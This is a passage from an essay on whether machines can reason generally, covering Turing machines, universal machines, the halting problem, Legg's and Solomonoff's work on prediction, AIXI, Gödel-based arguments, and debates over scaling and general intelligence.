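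The prediction is also hard to test. Schaengold says the SolidGoldMagikarp problem seems to have been fixed, and its cause probably had little to do with number formats. Fixing one blind spot doesn't refute him, since he claims only that there will always be others. He is probably right, but people can say the same of themselves. The prediction would count against machine reason only if machines' blind spots were much worse than ours, and we can't judge that from the size of a computer's memory.

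### When imitation may be enough

Ross compares computers to flight simulators, which train real pilots without flying anywhere. The comparison is less convincing for addition, because a simulated flight doesn't take anyone to Paris, but a simulated addition of 68 and 57 still gives the user the answer they wanted, 125. Rapaport similarly says that an emulation can sometimes be the real thing, particularly if what it emulates consists of processing information, as he thinks cognition does.

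Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, apply this idea to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a chain of thought before they answer. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. They argue that someone can have this ability without understanding why the steps work. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults often use rules of thumb whose basis they don't know. By this definition, a model that imitates a person thinking aloud, checks what it has written and corrects its mistakes is reasoning, even if it understands nothing.

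Some of Kempt and Lavie's disagreement with Ross is about words. Ross says that the adding he means is a form of understanding, distinct even from following an algorithm. Kempt and Lavie make understanding optional. Both sides could agree about everything a model did to solve a problem and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning.

But Kempt and Lavie do think that understanding makes a difference. They describe simulated reasoning as brittle, because it can fail on matters of common sense and one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. They also consider it only part of what people do when they reason. Unlike Ross's distinction, this one has practical consequences that researchers can measure, and better models might reduce the difference.

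One finding they report complicates their account. On some tasks, models did as well with meaningless filler as with written reasoning, but could not do the task without one or the other. When the models used filler, they can't have solved the problem by imitating a person thinking aloud. The extra text seems to have given them room for calculation that nobody could read, and they may still have been reasoning.

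### Is the brain too complex to model?

Ross allows that a machine could imitate a person perfectly, but Landgrebe and Smith think even the imitation is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they argue that no one will ever build AGI, which they define as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes about as well as people do with the problems around them. In their view, the only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. This would require a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves, and they argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system like the brain.

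They consider this limit permanent and compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They say this limit rules out machines with the general cognitive ability of a crow, let alone a person. They answer the objection that someone might invent new mathematics by saying that this would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus. They add that eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, concluded that no such advance would come.

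Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical limit. He distinguishes the claim that no currently known method can model complex systems from the claim that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, but their evidence supports only the first. They cite the halting problem proof as an example of what they mean by impossibility, but they have no comparable proof of their own, and the opinions of Feynman and Heisenberg can't replace one.

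Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs such a model. People hold conversations even though they can't predict exactly what someone will say next. A self-driving car that has fewer serious accidents overall than a human driver is better, even if it isn't perfectly safe. Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers, which engineers built without a complete mathematical analysis. On emulating the brain, Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

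These replies don't show that AGI is possible, and Rapaport doesn't say that they do. There may also be stronger arguments on the other side. Kempt and Lavie discuss a mathematical proof, offered by Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), that recreating human-level cognition by computation would take impossible amounts of resources, even under idealized conditions. Kempt and Lavie answer by pointing to what reasoning models can already do. That doesn't refute the proof, but it is a good reason to ask whether the proof's assumptions apply to how engineers build these models.

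Landgrebe and Smith made one empirically testable claim. As Rapaport quotes them, they said it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network whose replies would suit any given conversation taken as a whole. If "any" means every conversation, no system or person has met that standard. If it means the range of conversations that ordinary people can manage, current language models come close enough that the claim now looks mistaken about how much data a network needs.

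## The reply that a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases

The main objection to the counting-to-infinity argument is that a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases. Nobody finishes counting, but the rule "add one" is short and applies to every whole number. The argument depends on the premise that a finite machine can cover only finitely many situations, and a machine that follows "add one" would be a counterexample. Ross would deny that any machine really follows such a rule, but the premise is about which cases a machine can get right, and he allows that a machine's answers could be perfect.

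### A machine that adds one

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time. Its next step depends only on what it reads and which of a fixed number of internal states it is in. Two working states are enough to add one to a binary number, whose place values are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The machine starts at the leftmost digit, in the state "find the end".

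| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the end | 0 | 0 | right | Find the end |
| Find the end | 1 | 1 | right | Find the end |
| Find the end | blank | blank | left | Carry |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | no move | Stop |
| Carry | blank | 1 | no move | Stop |

The "carry" rows do what a child does when adding 1 to 1,299. The nines at the end become zeros, and the next digit goes up. Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine works like this:

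1. It passes over all four digits without changing them, reaches the blank square after them, steps back and switches to "carry".
2. It reads the last 1, writes 0 and moves left, so the tape shows 1010.
3. It reads another 1, writes 0 and moves left, so the tape shows 1000.
4. It reads 0, writes 1 and stops. The tape shows 1100, which is twelve.

If every digit is 1, as in 111 (seven), the machine turns them all into 0s, reaches the blank square on the left and writes a 1 there. The result is 1000, or eight.

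We can know that the machine works for every number without testing each one. Every binary number ends in some number *k* of 1s, possibly none, with a 0 or a blank square just before them. The machine turns those 1s into 0s and puts a 1 in the square before them. The old 1s were worth 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 and the new 1 is worth 2<sup>*k*</sup>, so the number goes up by one, whatever *k* is.

A lookup table for the same job needs a separate entry for each number. It needs 1,024 entries for numbers of up to ten binary digits, about a million for up to twenty digits, and about 10<sup>30</sup> for up to a hundred. The machine needs six rows for all of them, and it processes a hundred-digit number in at most 202 steps.

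The six rows are also a lookup table, in a way. Garret (2024), in *Computation*, describes the control mechanism of any Turing machine as a big lookup table that lists what to do for each state and symbol. But each row here gives the next move for a single digit, not the answer to a sum. The machine can use the same row thousands of times in one calculation because it writes down its results so far and works from them. A short list can therefore cover infinitely many cases if the machine keeps applying it to what it has written.

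### One machine that can do the work of any other

A machine that multiplies needs a different table, but Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, showed that a single machine can perform the tasks of all such machines.

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing assumed that such a person has a limited number of states of mind and can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. A machine with a finite table of rules can then copy the person's work step by step, with one internal state for each state of mind.

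Turing also saw that a machine's table is text, which another machine can read. He numbered the states and symbols and turned each row into a string of letters, with semicolons between rows. In his code, D followed by one or more As stands for a state. A blank is D, the digit 0 is DC and the digit 1 is DCC. If "carry" is state number two, the row that turns a 1 into a 0 and moves left becomes DAADCCDCLDAA, where L means left.

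The universal machine starts with some other machine's table on its tape, written in this code. After the table it keeps a record of what would be on the other machine's tape, which square that machine would be reading and what state it would be in. It then repeats three operations:

1. It marks the current state and symbol in the latest record.
2. It searches the stored table, comparing letters, until it finds the row for that state and symbol.
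3. It writes a new record with the changes that the row calls for, and erases its marks.

The universal machine's own table never changes. To make the machine do something else, someone puts a different table on the tape. Garret says Turing had invented software, and sees only three reasons to build new hardware once people have a universal machine: to go faster, to use less energy, or to do something no Turing machine can do.

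This removes Descartes's need for one organ per action, because the parts stay the same while the program changes. Someone who agrees with Descartes could still object that the tape would need a separate instruction for each situation. A program that listed a response to every combination of forty yes-or-no facts would be as impractical as a trillion organs.

Some programs are much shorter than the list they replace. "Act if more than twenty of the facts are true" covers all trillion combinations, and a machine can follow it by counting. Most ways of assigning "act" or "don't act" to the combinations can't be shortened like this, because there are far more possible assignments than short programs. So Descartes could still be right in practice if sensible behaviour had no pattern that a program could exploit. But people have finite brains and still behave sensibly in situations they have never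 met, which suggests that there is a lot of pattern to exploit.

### How small a universal machine can be

A universal machine, which can carry out any computation, can be small. In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked how small, and researchers have competed to answer him ever since. Marvin Minsky found one with seven states and four symbols in 1962. Yurii Rogozhin later found one with four states and six symbols that needs only 22 instructions, less than four times as many as the add-one machine. Woods and Neary (2015) reported in *Yurii Rogozhin's Contributions to the Field of Small Universal Turing Machines* that nobody had found a universal machine of the standard kind with fewer instructions. In *Four Small Universal Turing Machines*, Neary and Woods (2009) matched it with a machine that has five states and five symbols, and also presented one with six states and four symbols.

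These machines can be so small because they imitate other Turing machines only indirectly. Rogozhin's imitates a 2-tag system, which repeatedly changes a string of letters. At each step, the system reads the first letter, adds the letters given by its rule for that letter to the end of the string, and deletes the first two letters. If the string is *abc* and the rule for *a* is "add *bc*", the next string is *cbc*. *What can we learn from universal Turing machines?* (2021) explains that a small machine of this kind is universal in the sense that it imitates a system like this, which can in turn imitate any Turing machine.

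To use a machine with such a small table, someone has to translate the program they want into rules for the tag system and write them on the tape in a long code. The machines are also slow. For decades the known methods made the smallest ones exponentially slow, but Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, report much faster methods. With their own small machines, the running time grows at most roughly as the sixth power of the original program's, so doubling the original time may multiply the small machine's time by up to 64.

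A universal machine also has a minimum size. Researchers have proved that a standard machine with two states and two symbols can't be universal, nor can one with three states and two symbols. In 2015, the question was still open for 39 combinations of states and symbols. Somewhere in that range, machines become able to do all computations instead of only some. Beyond that point, a bigger table can make a machine faster or easier to program, but it doesn't add to what the machine can compute with unlimited time and tape.

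A machine with 22 instructions is already fully general in what it can compute. Computational generality therefore doesn't grow the way counting does, with each larger machine a little more general and none ever fully general. Garret adds that universality is hard to avoid in any system of much complexity, and that people could build a universal machine out of Lego.

But this also shows that universality alone is not enough for reasoning. Nobody would say that Rogozhin's table of 22 instructions can reason. It can run any program, but it does nothing of interest until someone gives it one.

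### Deutsch: the right program, not more power

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls this kind of change the "jump to universality". People improve a system bit by bit for some limited purpose, and then a small further change makes it able to do everything in its domain, as place notation did for numerals. The notes at NYU ITP summarize his view as the claim that systems keep changing until they can adapt without limit, but many number systems never reached that point, which suggests that this is at most a tendency.

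In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the idea to minds. He says that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can do whatever any other computer can. It follows that people could think anything an AGI could think if they had enough time and memory, and technology can supply both. Deutsch uses this to argue that AGIs won't be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. The same reasoning implies that faster hardware can't make new kinds of thought possible.

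Deutsch thinks the missing piece is the program. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that after the discovery that computation is universal, one camp held that AGI was impossible anyway and another that it was imminent. He thinks both were mistaken. In his essay for the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that the field had made no progress whatever in six decades. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objects that some kinds of neural networks and other methods for reasoning about probabilities were an important advance. Deutsch would probably not accept them as a counterexample, since a summary of one of his talks, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*, includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

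Deutsch's main example is chess. A chess program has a fixed goal, and he says every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the program's attention to moves likely to achieve it. An AGI would have to be able to do the opposite, such as deciding in the middle of a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or inventing a new game. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticizing their guesses, and that their goals are guesses too. He concludes that giving an AI more and more predetermined abilities will never make it general, and that programmers will have to give up setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

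The part of this about computation is much better supported than the part about training. If the laws of physics allow a computer to emulate a brain, some program does what a brain does. But that doesn't mean people must understand the program before they can produce it, and Deutsch's own account of human evolution is evidence that they needn't. He argues that innovation brought our ancestors almost no benefit, because in most generations nobody made any progress, and that the human brain evolved because it helped people copy and preserve what their elders knew. On this account, selection for good copying produced creatures that could create new knowledge, without anyone specifying how.

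Training a language model to predict human writing also rewards good copying. Deutsch distinguishes copying a behaviour by working out what it is for from "aping" it, which needs no understanding and works only for fairly simple behaviours. He could say that language models only ape. But that would be a claim about what training produces, and it has to be checked against what the models do, since universality can't settle it.

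### Real computers have finite memory

Turing's machines never run out of tape, but any real computer has limited memory, and infinitely many programs are too long to fit in it. So a critic can say that no real machine is universal and that the counting argument still applies to all the machines we could ever have. Deutsch can't answer by appealing to abstract machines, since he says in *Constructor Theory* that only physical objects can compute.

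Strictly speaking, the critic is right, because a real computer has finitely many states and a lookup table could in principle list what it does in each one. But the same may be true of people. If it is, and finite memory rules out reasoning, then it rules out human reasoning too.

Even Turing's machines don't need infinite memory to complete a calculation. Garret distinguishes "unbounded" from "infinite" by imagining a factory that makes more paper tape whenever the machine needs it, so that the machine has only a finite amount at any moment. For example, the add-one machine uses at most 102 squares for a hundred-digit number. There is no largest amount of tape it might need, just as there is no largest number.

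Linguists who follow Chomsky distinguish competence from performance. Competence is what the rules someone has learned would let her do, and performance is what she actually does, given her limited memory, time and attention. Someone who loses track of a sentence with ten nested clauses still knows the grammar of her language, and with a pencil she could work out what the sentence means.

The add-one machine's competence can also exceed its performance. If its tape has no square to the left of the first digit and it is given 111, it turns all the digits into 0s and then has nowhere to write the 1. Once someone attaches another square, the same six rows give the right answer. Blank storage alone doesn't extend the range of a lookup table that stops at 999, because somebody still has to work out the new entries and write them in.

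The same is true of people with paper. Turing pointed out that we can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. We have to compare them digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil. He thought that more writing could always take the place of more complicated states of mind. In a passage quoted in *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013), he adds that someone can stop in the middle of a calculation, forget it and carry on later if she leaves herself a note on how to continue. Many people who can't multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads can do it on paper, using a method they already know.

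The distinction is easy to abuse, because a defender of any machine could blame all its failures on performance. There should be some independent sign that the machine has the rule. One good sign is that its failures start when its memory runs out, and start later when it has more memory. Occasional mistakes can also limit performance. If someone gets each step right 99.9% of the time and her mistakes are independent, she has only about a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake. More paper will help her only if she uses it to check her work.

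### Universality does not provide the program

The add-one machine refutes the counting argument's unstated premise, but it doesn't show that any finite program can reason. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing argued that his machines could do anything a person can do by a definite method. People may not reason by a definite method, but even if they don't, a computer might be able to emulate their brains.

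Garret thinks it is hard even to imagine a machine that could do more than a Turing machine, because its designers would have to describe it in words or drawings, and a computer can reproduce any words or drawings. But a computer that can print a machine's description can't necessarily do what the machine would do. For example, a device that solves the halting problem can be described in one sentence, but no Turing machine can solve that problem. Deutsch's appeal to physics is a better argument, though it depends on whether the laws of physics allow a computer to emulate everything that physical objects do.

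Turing's code can turn any table into a whole number by replacing each letter with a digit. The table for his first example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, becomes a number with 47 digits. A program for general reasoning, if one exists, would have a finite number too, so someone who counted for long enough would reach it. But that number could easily have millions of digits, and the person counting couldn't recognize it without trying out the programs. Deutsch expects that we would know an AGI when we saw one, but he doesn't think this will help anyone create one.

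## Whether any reasoner could be universal

The conclusion of the counting-to-infinity argument is that machines can't have universal reason. If universal reason means a single ability to solve every well-defined problem, mathematicians can prove this conclusion. But their proofs apply to machines of any size and speed, and nothing suggests that people can do what the proofs rule out.

### The halting problem

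Some programs finish and others run forever. Turing proved in the 1930s that nobody can write a program that determines which will happen for any program and any input. Yates (1998), in *What computers can't do*, sketches a short proof that starts by numbering all the programs.

1. Suppose someone has written the checker.
2. Use it to write a program called D. Given a number *i*, D checks whether program number *i* would ever finish with *i* as its input. If not, D outputs 0. If so, D runs that program and outputs its answer plus one.
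3. D always finishes, and it is a program, so it has a number of its own. Call this number *d*.
4. Given *d*, D outputs program *d*'s answer plus one. But program *d* is D, so its answer would have to be one more than itself.

No number is one more than itself, so the checker can't exist. The contradiction arises because a checker for all programs would also have to work for programs that contain the checker. More computing power doesn't help, because the proof already allows unlimited time and memory. The infinite number of programs isn't the obstacle either, since a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases.

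People also lack a general method for working out whether a program will halt. It's easy to write a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. In 1742 Christian Goldbach raised the question of whether such a number exists, and nobody has answered it, so nobody knows whether the program will halt. People and computers can both work out whether many other programs will halt.

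### A sequence that always does the opposite

A proof similar to the one about whether programs halt applies to prediction, which is much closer to what people do every day. Suppose a predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, guessing each next digit. Anything a computer can store, such as a text or a weather record, can take this form. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point.

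For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence that it gets wrong every time. You can build the sequence by running the predictor, writing down the opposite of its guess, and repeating this on what you have written so far. The table shows this for three simple predictors, each of which guesses 0 until it has something to copy.

| Predictor | Sequence it always gets wrong |
|---|---|
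| Copies the last symbol | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 ... |
| Copies the symbol two places back | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 ... |
| Copies the symbol four places back | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 ... |

Each predictor in the table learns the sequence that the one above it fails to learn, but then fails on a longer pattern. We can avoid doubling the distance forever by using a single predictor that looks for the shortest block that, when repeated, fits the sequence so far. It learns every repeating sequence, however long the block is, so one finite rule can replace the whole table and every row we might add.

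The block-finder also has an opposite sequence, which is a 1 followed by 0s forever. The predictor fails because it keeps guessing that the next digit will be another 1. Even the simplest predictor in the table learns this sequence after two mistakes. We could improve the block-finder by letting it ignore the beginning of a sequence, but the improved version would also have an opposite sequence.

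Random guessing doesn't avoid the problem. If a predictor gives probabilities instead of definite guesses, we can always write down whichever symbol it considers less likely, and it will do no better than someone tossing a coin. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1963 against the idea of a universal learning machine. The argument also applies to people, if a computer could in principle simulate how they make predictions.

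### Legg's theorem and the ladder without a top

Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. He measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

The proof uses the opposite sequence, which a program can generate with only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 50, the opposite sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. The predictor fails on that sequence, so it can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,050 bits. A short predictor therefore always fails on some fairly simple sequence.

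Legg also showed that some predictors are only slightly larger than this minimum. For a limit of 1,000 bits, about 1,021 bits plus a fixed overhead is enough. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that go on producing symbols forever. It runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side until the stored number of them have produced the next symbol, then predicts the symbol given by one whose output matches the sequence so far. The stored number is hard to find because no program can calculate it for every limit. A short program that did so would give us a short predictor with unlimited scope, which the theorem rules out.

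So there is no most general predictor, as the counting picture suggests. To learn all sequences up to one more bit of complexity, a predictor needs about one more bit itself, and there is always a sequence it still can't learn. But the comparison with counting is imperfect, because even the simplest predictors cover infinitely many cases. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, no matter how complex its beginning. The theorem limits learning all sequences up to some level of complexity, but a simple predictor can still be right about many complex ones.

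It also suggests that no short and elegant formula will produce a very general predictor. Legg proved that, beyond some level of generality, mathematicians working in a given formal system can't prove that any particular predictor is that general. He puts the level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, or only about 125 characters of plain text. He concludes that at some point the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental.

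### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, learns to predict every sequence a computer can generate, but no computer can run it. It starts with every program that might be generating the sequence and gives a program of length *L* bits a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs that contradict the sequence so far and predicts the next symbol by combining the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

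Suppose the sequence so far is ten 0s, and only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and prints 0s forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints ten 0s followed by 1s. The shorter program has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 1 appears, the shorter program no longer fits.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a limit on the predictor's total error. He scores each prediction by its loss in bits, which is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual next symbol. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 1 and a quarter gives 2. The losses add up to −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, that program alone contributes 2<sup>−100</sup> to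 this probability, so the total loss can never exceed 100 bits. The predictor loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, even if the sequence goes on forever.

The same limit shows why no computer can run the predictor. If one could, we could build the opposite sequence, on which the predictor would lose at least 1 at every step, so its total loss would grow without limit. In practice, the difficulty is that some programs produce nothing for a long time, and the halting problem means there is no general way to find out whether they will ever produce the next symbol.

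Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended the idea from prediction to action. At each step, his ideal agent, AIXI, receives an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well it is doing. It considers every program that could be producing these observations and rewards in response to its actions, again giving more weight to shorter ones. It then takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter's course on the theory, describes an optimal agent for an arbitrary unknown environment that has "essentially all aspects of rational intelligence", but no computer can run AIXI either.

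### How to approach an ideal that no computer can reach

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but a computer can approximate it by running only programs up to a certain length for a certain time. As we raise both limits, the estimated probability of the next symbol converges to the ideal value. Counting doesn't approach infinity in this way, because no number is closer to infinity than any other. The ideal prediction is an ordinary number, such as 0.97, so an estimate of 0.96 is closer to it than 0.9 is. But we can't tell how close an estimate is, and the next one may be worse.

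*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that any ideal for a perfect agent should at least allow this kind of approximation. The original form of AIXI doesn't, as Leike and Hutter showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). For instance, if two actions are equally good, better and better estimates may keep changing which one looks best. Leike and Hutter solve this by accepting any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best, which gives a version that a computer can approximate.

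Approximation is possible in principle, but it takes an enormous amount of computation. Legg describes a fixed, short program that learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps once *n* is large enough. This includes practically every sequence anyone could ever generate, so the higher rungs of Legg's ladder are needed only for sequences that are practically impossible to compute. But after seeing *n* symbols, his program has to run every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each. The total is about 4 million steps after 10 symbols and about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> after 50 symbols, which is about six letters of ordinary text. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 160,000 years for those 50 symbols, and each further symbol would multiply the time by four.

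Hutter's own bounded version of AIXI has a similar problem. It considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, and the computation for each decision doubles with every bit added to the maximum length.

Useful approximations must therefore avoid trying everything. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives an example from another hard problem, finding the shortest route through many cities. Exact solutions can take impossibly long in the worst case, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. General prediction is uncomputable, while route-finding is only slow, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for general prediction. Legg notes that practical predictors, such as those based on data compression, learn some complex sequences and not others. Still, the example shows that when an exact answer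 would take too long to compute, a practical method can sometimes find one nearly as good. Machines that reason well would need approximations of this kind, and people presumably do too.

### Is Solomonoff's predictor universal?

In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2006) credits Solomonoff with a unique and universal starting point for learning from evidence. Philosophers have disputed both that it is unique and that it is universal.

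The starting point isn't unique because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In an ordinary language, "print 0s forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s". Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the second program could be shorter in a different language, and a predictor using that language would expect a 1 after ten 0s. He compares this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for things that are green if people observe them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and someone who grew up with "grue" might find "all emeralds are grue" the simpler hypothesis.

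Solomonoff's defenders reply that the choice of language matters less and less, because predictors based on different languages almost always come to agree as they see more data. When critics object that nobody can run these predictors, the defenders answer that we can use approximations. Neth argues that the two replies conflict. Any approximation we can run assigns zero probability to some sequence, and another approximation may assign that same sequence a positive probability. For example, a predictor that treats every symbol as a coin toss can never learn a sequence of endless 0s, but a predictor that always predicts 0 gets it right from the start. Two approximations can therefore disagree forever, even with the same evidence.

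Sterkenburg objects to the word "universal". The guarantee covers only sequences that a computer could generate, perhaps with some randomness, and nature may not produce such sequences. Solomonoff's predictor could instead be called universal because it does about as well as any method people could use, but no computer can carry it out, so people can't use it. If we stop its calculations early by a definite rule, we get an ordinary predictor with an opposite sequence. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He also doubts that the preference for short programs explains the guarantee, which needs only that every possible program gets some weight.

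David Hume asked what entitles us to assume that the future will resemble the past. According to an essay on the website Glass Bead, Solomonoff's theory doesn't answer this question, because it shows only that predictors which assume the world is computable are reliable if it is.

Any predictor depends on its assumptions about which sequences are likely. There are eight sequences of three bits, and whatever a predictor guesses for the first bit, it is right for four of them. The same is true of the second and third bits, so every predictor, including a person, gets exactly 12 of the 24 guesses right across all eight sequences. One predictor can do better than another only if some sequences are more likely than others. Hibbard (2008) proved a related result about a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

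These objections refute the claim that Solomonoff's method needs no assumptions. They are much weaker as objections to the possibility of general reasoning, which requires only assumptions that suit the world we live in. People who expect emeralds to stay green make such an assumption, and it has served them well, although they can't prove that it will continue to.

### Lucas and Penrose on human insight

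The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do something no machine can, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 onwards. Both rely on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for proving things from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, leaves some statements neither proved nor disproved. One such statement amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system is consistent, the statement is true, because the system can't prove it.

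Lucas and Penrose say that we can see that a formal system's Gödel sentence is true, although the system can't prove it. They argue that we can do this for any system proposed as a model of our reasoning, so no such system captures everything we can do. Since a computer running a program is equivalent to a formal system in the relevant respect, they conclude that human insight must exceed any algorithm.

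The standard reply is that we can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, then the statement is true. The system can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, we would have to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas and Penrose therefore need to show that people can recognize consistency when machines cannot, particularly in a system complicated enough to describe human reasoning.

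Mathematicians have been wrong about whether their own systems are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system meant as a foundation for arithmetic. When he published the first volume in 1893, he admitted that people might dispute one of its axioms, but he was confident that nobody could show that the system led to false conclusions. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from that axiom. Penrose can answer that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that what matters is the reasoning they would accept in the end. But Gödel's theorems allow for the possibility that this reasoning follows some very long algorithm, which we might not be able to recognize as ours or know to be consistent.

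Even if Lucas and Penrose are right, people don't have universal reason. Their argument would show that no single algorithm can match human mathematical insight, but not that human insight can solve every problem. Machines could still reason well about medicine, law and most of mathematics, since very little of that work involves judging the consistency of formal systems.

### Pinker and Aaronson on general intelligence

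Steven Pinker thinks the idea of general intelligence is confused even without these mathematical limits. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), he suggests defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent then depends on whether you want to win or lose, and a smart move under professional rules may be a mistake under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He expects better and better gadgets rather than one all-purpose intelligence, and asks why anyone should care whether the best driving system would also make a good babysitter.

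Scott Aaronson admits he has no definition of general intelligence, but he thinks an example makes one unnecessary. His example is an AI that says whatever Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. If thinking is computation, such a machine is possible in principle, since it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson says almost everyone would call it superintelligent, so whether anyone can build one is an engineering question.

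Pinker replies that Einstein was not brilliant at everything, and cites Einstein's proposal for a world government. He also argues that speed is of limited use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. For example, a computer a thousand times faster could run Legg's program to make a prediction after about 55 symbols in the time it previously took for 50. Aaronson answers that his machine would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before it got the extra speed, so it would not be searching blindly. This is a good answer about thinking, though Pinker is also right that experiments would still take time.

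In a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. We can list flight, great strength and X-ray vision, and we would recognize someone who had them all, but he argues that no single physiology produces them. Flying machines and X-ray machines work in different ways. He makes a similar argument about IQ. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but he likens this to an overall rating for cars, which doesn't explain how an engine works.

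Aaronson responds by imagining a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic might reasonably ask why anyone would expect one machine to do such different things. This would have been sound practical advice about how hard each of them would be, but wrong as an argument that the device made no sense.

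The computer is a good example for Aaronson, because one universal machine can do all those tasks. But it partly supports Pinker too, since for most of the computer's history people had to write a separate program for each task. Someone could accept that a single machine can run every program and still expect its abilities to be a collection of gadgets.

Pinker's argument is strongest against the idea that intelligence is a substance that solves any problem if you have enough of it. It is weaker against general reasoning, because a mechanism can have a definite structure and still be useful for many purposes. Pinker mentions that intelligent systems use logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities, which matter in medicine as much as in basketball. A system that got better at using them might improve at many tasks at once, including some its builders had never considered.

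## The case that general reasoning emerges from scale

If a program for general reasoning exists, nobody can find it by counting through all possible programs, but people who expect general reasoning to come from scaling think training can find it. They see training as a search that favours general procedures, because a general procedure needs fewer resources to predict text than a growing list of answers does.

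### Training as a search

Adjusting a network's weights changes its procedure, so training counts as a search over procedures. More training compute allows a longer search, and a larger network makes more procedures available. The search is guided, because each adjustment goes in a direction that would have improved recent predictions.

If the training text contains many sums, a network that stored each answer separately would use some of its capacity on every one. Learning a procedure for addition would leave more capacity for predicting other text, and the network would also be better at predicting the answers to new sums.

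The best-known historical case for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. Sutton describes a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He argues that built-in knowledge helps at first but later limits further progress, and that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He wants researchers to build systems that can make discoveries instead of programming in what people have already discovered.

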